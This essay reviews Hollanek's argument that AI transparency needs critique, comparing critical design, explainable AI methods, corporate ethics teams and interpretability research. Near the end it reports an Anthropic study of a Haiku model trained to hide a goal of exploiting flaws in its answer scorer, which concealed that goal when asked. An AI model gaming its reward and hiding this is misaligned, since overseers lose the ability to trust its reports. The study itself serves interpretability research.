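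The third idea is Cameron Tonkinwise's "anti-progressive" design. He observes that users will happily learn a new way of doing things if it is easier or more pleasant, so designers come to treat every such change as progress. He thinks designers should learn to prefer futures that don't look like an advance on the present.

A critical designer might label each clip on the video site with the number of minutes the company expects it to keep the viewer watching. In a critical making workshop, engineers and viewers could build a small recommender together and argue about what it should measure. An anti-progressive designer might ask whether the page needs recommendations at all, even if removing them made it less convenient.

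Hollanek doesn't work out cases like these. He offers the practices as directions for research, without specifying or testing a procedure, and says more work is needed on how they could influence the design of AI. The goal also changes near the end, where he writes that combining design with critique would be an attempt at "becoming self-conscious" rather than at making things transparent. A self-conscious designer may well build a better recommender, but someone would still need to explain it to the viewer.

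### What is critical about critical design?

Jeffrey and Shaowen Bardzell, who study human-computer interaction, argued in 2013 that critical design's central concepts and methods are unclear and difficult to adopt. This is a serious problem for Hollanek, who needs working designers to adopt them. Dunne and Raby say in the book Hollanek quotes that critical design has nothing to do with Critical Theory or the Frankfurt School. They mean critical thinking in the everyday sense of not taking things for granted, which a table with compasses can encourage without revealing anything about who profits from phones.

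The Bardzells supplied what was missing by drawing on about 150 years of critical thought for ideas designers could use. Hollanek could do the same, but he would have to say which ideas to use and how a team building a recommender should apply them.

Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira raised a different complaint in 2014. They argued that critical design reflects the outlook of privileged designers, mostly in Europe, whose imagined future dystopias depict hardships that people elsewhere already live with. Mareis, Greiner-Petter and Renner, in *Critical by Design?*, largely agree that critical movements in design have hardly ever overcome their "Anglo-European biases", and admit that most contributors to their own book are white and Western. They still see value in criticism from within design, provided it includes self-criticism.

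Critical making is less open to Prado and Oliveira's objection than critical design is, because participants do the criticising themselves. A company could invite the workers who remove violent clips, or the maker of a short film that the recommender never shows, to take part, but it might not act on what they said.

### Critics on the payroll

Hollanek asks whether critique can be genuine inside a company or must stay outside the design process, but he does not answer. Inside a company, it might become one more step in production, so that firms learn to anticipate objections when they design products. He mentions Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI, and the Ethics and Society team that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set up in 2017.

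DeepMind's team did not last as a distinct unit. By 2024, a council chaired by executives reviewed projects at Google DeepMind, the merged company. At Microsoft, Aether survived as an advisory body, but the newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off its Ethics and Society team while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. That team had invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do, and a large company is unlikely to come much closer to Hollanek's proposal.

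These cases suggest that the employer decides how long internal critique continues. Outside critics have more freedom but know less. Chaslot, who has been in both positions, says Google fired him for trying to give users more control over recommendations. Google didn't address this claim when MIT Technology Review asked. After he left, he could publish whatever he found but could no longer look up how often YouTube had recommended a video.

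## Citations, explainable AI research and Hollanek's later work

As of early 2026, Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly works, counted 21 works citing Hollanek's article. The count does not show how those works used it. Lo (2022) and Toy (2023), who wrote about AI transparency in the same journal, do not cite the article.

Stamboliev's *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (2023) lists Hollanek's paper in its references but never mentions him in the text. Stamboliev credits other writers for the points that resemble Hollanek's. The two arguments are worth comparing, but their resemblance is not evidence that one influenced the other.

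### Explaining the algorithm or the policy

Stamboliev, a media philosopher at the University of Vienna, starts with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to flag parents who might be committing fraud. It penalised people who were not Dutch or had a second nationality. The authorities wrongly demanded repayment from thousands of caregivers, many of whom fell into poverty or lost custody of their children, and the government eventually resigned.

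Stamboliev thinks that officials might have stopped the algorithm sooner if it had been explained to them, but admits that this is speculation. An explanation would have helped the families much less, because they had no way to intervene even if they had understood their risk scores.

Stamboliev mainly criticises explainable AI for treating the algorithm as a broken part that can be repaired separately from the policy it serves. In the Dutch case, that policy included a harsh reading of the law and, according to Stamboliev, rewards for uncovering fraud. Even a perfect account of how the model calculated its scores would have left out both. Researchers also tend to write explanations for the people who use a system's decisions, such as tax officials, and not for the people those decisions affect.

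Hollanek would agree with most of this, but he holds designers mainly responsible for change. Stamboliev wants citizens to have a say before an authority introduces a system, perhaps through a public vote or a trial that citizens evaluate. One model is a citizens' council on climate policy in Berlin, whose members were chosen by lot.

Stamboliev also points to Austria, where an early test of an algorithm for recommending training and jobs showed that it disadvantaged women and people over 50. Stamboliev credits protests by journalists, campaigners and researchers with keeping it out of use, but does not examine what else may have contributed. This is only one case, but in it outside critics affected a system before its launch, which is earlier than in most of Hollanek's examples of critique. The critics needed the test results, so some ordinary technical transparency helped them.

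The word "postcritical" in Stamboliev's title comes from the literary scholar Rita Felski. Stamboliev uses it for an approach that keeps critique but tries to bring it closer to people's everyday experience and give them some power to act. Hollanek also wants critique to challenge power, but he says much less about how the people subject to that power would challenge it.

### Seeing, knowing and being able to act

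Hollanek does not cite a well-known earlier critique of transparency, Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018. The omission is surprising because Kate Crawford also co-created the Amazon Echo map and the study of ImageNet that Hollanek relies on. Ananny and Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and question the assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it.

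Hollanek agrees with Ananny and Crawford that seeing something is not the same as understanding it, and his dismantled smartphone illustrates this. He also shares their recommendation to look across a system, at the people, institutions and machines it connects, as well as inside it. The Echo map does this by following the speaker from the mine to the rubbish heap.

Hollanek differs from Ananny and Crawford over what revealing something achieves. He calls revelation "the condition necessary for resistance" and still regards transparency as a worthy goal if it comes from critique. Ananny and Crawford doubt the ideal itself. They argue that disclosure may change nothing if nobody can make the powerful respond to it, and that it can expose vulnerable people to harm. They add that an organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find.

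Suppose a critic proves that the imaginary video site recommends whatever keeps people watching longest. Viewers may be annoyed but stay because the film-makers they like publish nowhere else. The critic has revealed a power relation, but the company has lost nothing. Hollanek's position allows for this, since revealing power relations can be necessary for resistance without being sufficient, but he does not say what else resistance requires.

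Revelation may not always be necessary. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw on the philosopher Joel Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system reached it. For example, a parent accused of benefit fraud could produce receipts and demand that an official reconsider the case. But the parent might never learn that the system was singling out people with two passports. Hollanek's claim is more convincing here, because discovering such a pattern takes information about many cases.

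### What Hollanek leaves out of explainable AI

Hollanek's only example of explainable AI is the Transparency by Design Network, which is unusual because its makers built it for inspection. Researchers often have to explain models that were not built for inspection. Hollanek does not mention LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for doing this.

LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the model's outputs change, and fits a much simpler model to those results. The simpler model serves as the explanation, but only for inputs close to the original one.

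SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a 60% chance of approval on average, but gives one applicant only 35%. SHAP might assign minus 20 points to the applicant's income, minus 10 to their postcode and plus 5 to their years in the same job, which together make up the 25-point gap. To find each share, it considers the different orders in which the inputs could be added and averages how much the prediction changes when that input joins. (With many inputs, this takes too long to do exactly, so programs estimate it.)

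These methods would have supported Hollanek's argument better than the network does. A LIME explanation is itself designed and looks simple, but it doesn't show readers where its simple model differs from the real one. SHAP can show that a postcode lowered an applicant's score but not why the lender uses postcodes, a weakness Loi and colleagues found in other explanations of refused loans.

Murray-Rust and colleagues, who study public services and do not cite Hollanek, find similar faults in most research on AI explanations. They call this research technical, because lay people struggle to understand it; narrow, because it covers the model and ignores its surroundings; and disconnected from any possibility of change.

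They cite experimental evidence that explanations may not help people as intended. In a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not make better use of those estimates. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Hollanek's article contains no such evidence on whether transparency helps people when engineers succeed in providing it.

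Explainable AI researchers have also changed their own field. Some work on what they call human-centred explainable AI, designing explanations to suit the people who will receive them, including lay users, and some now study the organisations in which people use AI. Hollanek's description of an engineering field concerned with the insides of models is therefore incomplete, although Murray-Rust and colleagues still think it fits most of the work.

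### Two meanings of "transparent"

Murray-Rust and colleagues also describe an ambiguity in the word "transparency" that affects Hollanek's central claim. Researchers in human-computer interaction often call a program transparent when its user sees through it to the task without noticing it, as a driver sees through a windscreen. In debates about accountability, transparency means seeing into the program.

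Hollanek says that there is "nothing natural about transparency by design", because designers learn to cover things up. This is plausible if transparency means being able to see how an object works, but backwards if it means being able to use a tool without noticing it, since a smooth surface that hides the workings is what makes a tool transparent in that sense.

The distinction also makes the conflict between design and critique less severe than Hollanek suggests. Someone watching a film on the video site wants to forget about the player. When choosing what to watch next, the same person may want to see how the recommender works. A designer can serve both wishes because they arise at different moments.

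### Transparency that people can use

Murray-Rust and colleagues propose their own standard, under which transparency is meaningful if it is technically feasible, relates to the lives of those affected, and helps them to act. Whether a measure meets this standard depends on who is using it. A freedom of information request may be useless to someone who cannot interpret the documents, but valuable to an organised group of residents.

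One of their examples comes from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where ImageNet's creators hired people to sort pictures. Amazon designed it so that workers could not share information about the people who commissioned the jobs. In response, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, which lets workers see how those people have treated other workers and avoid jobs from anyone with a record of behaving badly.

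Irani and Silberman called a 2014 article about Turkopticon "From critical design to critical infrastructure". Turkopticon comes closer to combining design with critique than any example in Hollanek's article, because it exposes an unequal relationship and is also a working product. But its makers built it outside Amazon, so it does not answer Hollanek's question about whether critique can survive inside a company.

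Such a standard is easier to apply than Hollanek's call for critique, since a team can check each of its three parts. It is also less ambitious, because residents could get a usable explanation of a parking fine and a working appeals process without anyone asking why the city automated its fines. Murray-Rust and colleagues try to avoid this by arguing that people should also be able to challenge the decision to commission a system. They admit that participation often gives citizens no real power to decide, and that those who take part tend to have influence already.

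### What researchers can see inside a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much harder to inspect than the networks of 2018. Murray-Rust and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could say precisely which inputs or parameters led such a model to a particular word. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already given partial explanations of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

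The team trained a substitute model to imitate the original's internal calculations. It consists of many small units called features, a large share of which correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features affected which others as the substitute computed the next word. They then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether its answer changed as they expected from the trace.

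In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a heat map over a picture, because it shows that the intermediate step helped produce the answer.

Another test shows why a model's own explanations are not enough. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model gave the school method of carrying the 1, which is a sensible way to add but was not the method it had used.

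Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model avoided revealing this goal when asked, but the traces showed some of the mechanisms behind it.

That last result partly answers Hollanek's question about whose interests a system serves. Researchers can sometimes find evidence that a model is pursuing a high score even when this conflicts with what its user wants. A similar study of the video site's recommender might find a feature that predicts how long someone will keep watching, and show that this feature determines which clips appear.

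The study would not explain why the company chose that target, who profits from it or who labelled the clips. Those answers are in contracts, accounts and the memories of employees. The Haiku study also depended on a company's willingness to examine its own product and publish the results, because outsiders cannot access the model's internal values. Hollanek's distinction between how a system works and whom it benefits therefore still applies, even with technical tools much better than the one he discussed.

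### From critique to toolkits

Hollanek has since written on other subjects, including "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the dead. In *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* (2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, he returned to the problem of putting critique into practice. These toolkits are sets of materials, such as guidelines, checklists, software or cards, meant to help teams turn ethical principles into design decisions. Large technology companies have published several.

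From earlier surveys of the toolkits, Hollanek concluded that most are based on a reductionist view of ethics, which treats it as a series of tasks that engineers can complete and separates ethical questions from political ones. He argues that this limits the toolkits' ability to challenge the status quo. For example, a checklist on bias and privacy can omit the question of whether the video site should maximise minutes watched.

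A review of surveys covers a crowded field efficiently, but its scope depends on what those surveys include. It is also better evidence of what toolkits contain than of how teams use them, since a good manager might use even a dull checklist to start a serious debate.

The second part of the article examines alternative toolkits that draw on feminist theory, critical design and posthumanism, a family of theories that question whether humans should be at the centre of ethics. Some use cards to prompt ideas and discussion. Their creators accept that ethics involves politics and can't be reduced to ticking boxes. Such a card might present the video site's team with Tonkinwise's doubts about progress, which the team couldn't settle by running a test.

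These toolkits give critique a form that a design team could use in an afternoon, which the 2020 article did not. But Hollanek analyses the toolkits' features, which doesn't establish whether a team that used the cards would build a different product. A company could also hold the discussion without changing what it does afterwards.

Hollanek accordingly suggests that people who make and use toolkits draw on a variety of them and avoid overstating how much change toolkits can bring about. Under this advice, someone could use a bias test alongside a feminist card deck, a combination that the word "only" in the 2020 abstract seemed to rule out.
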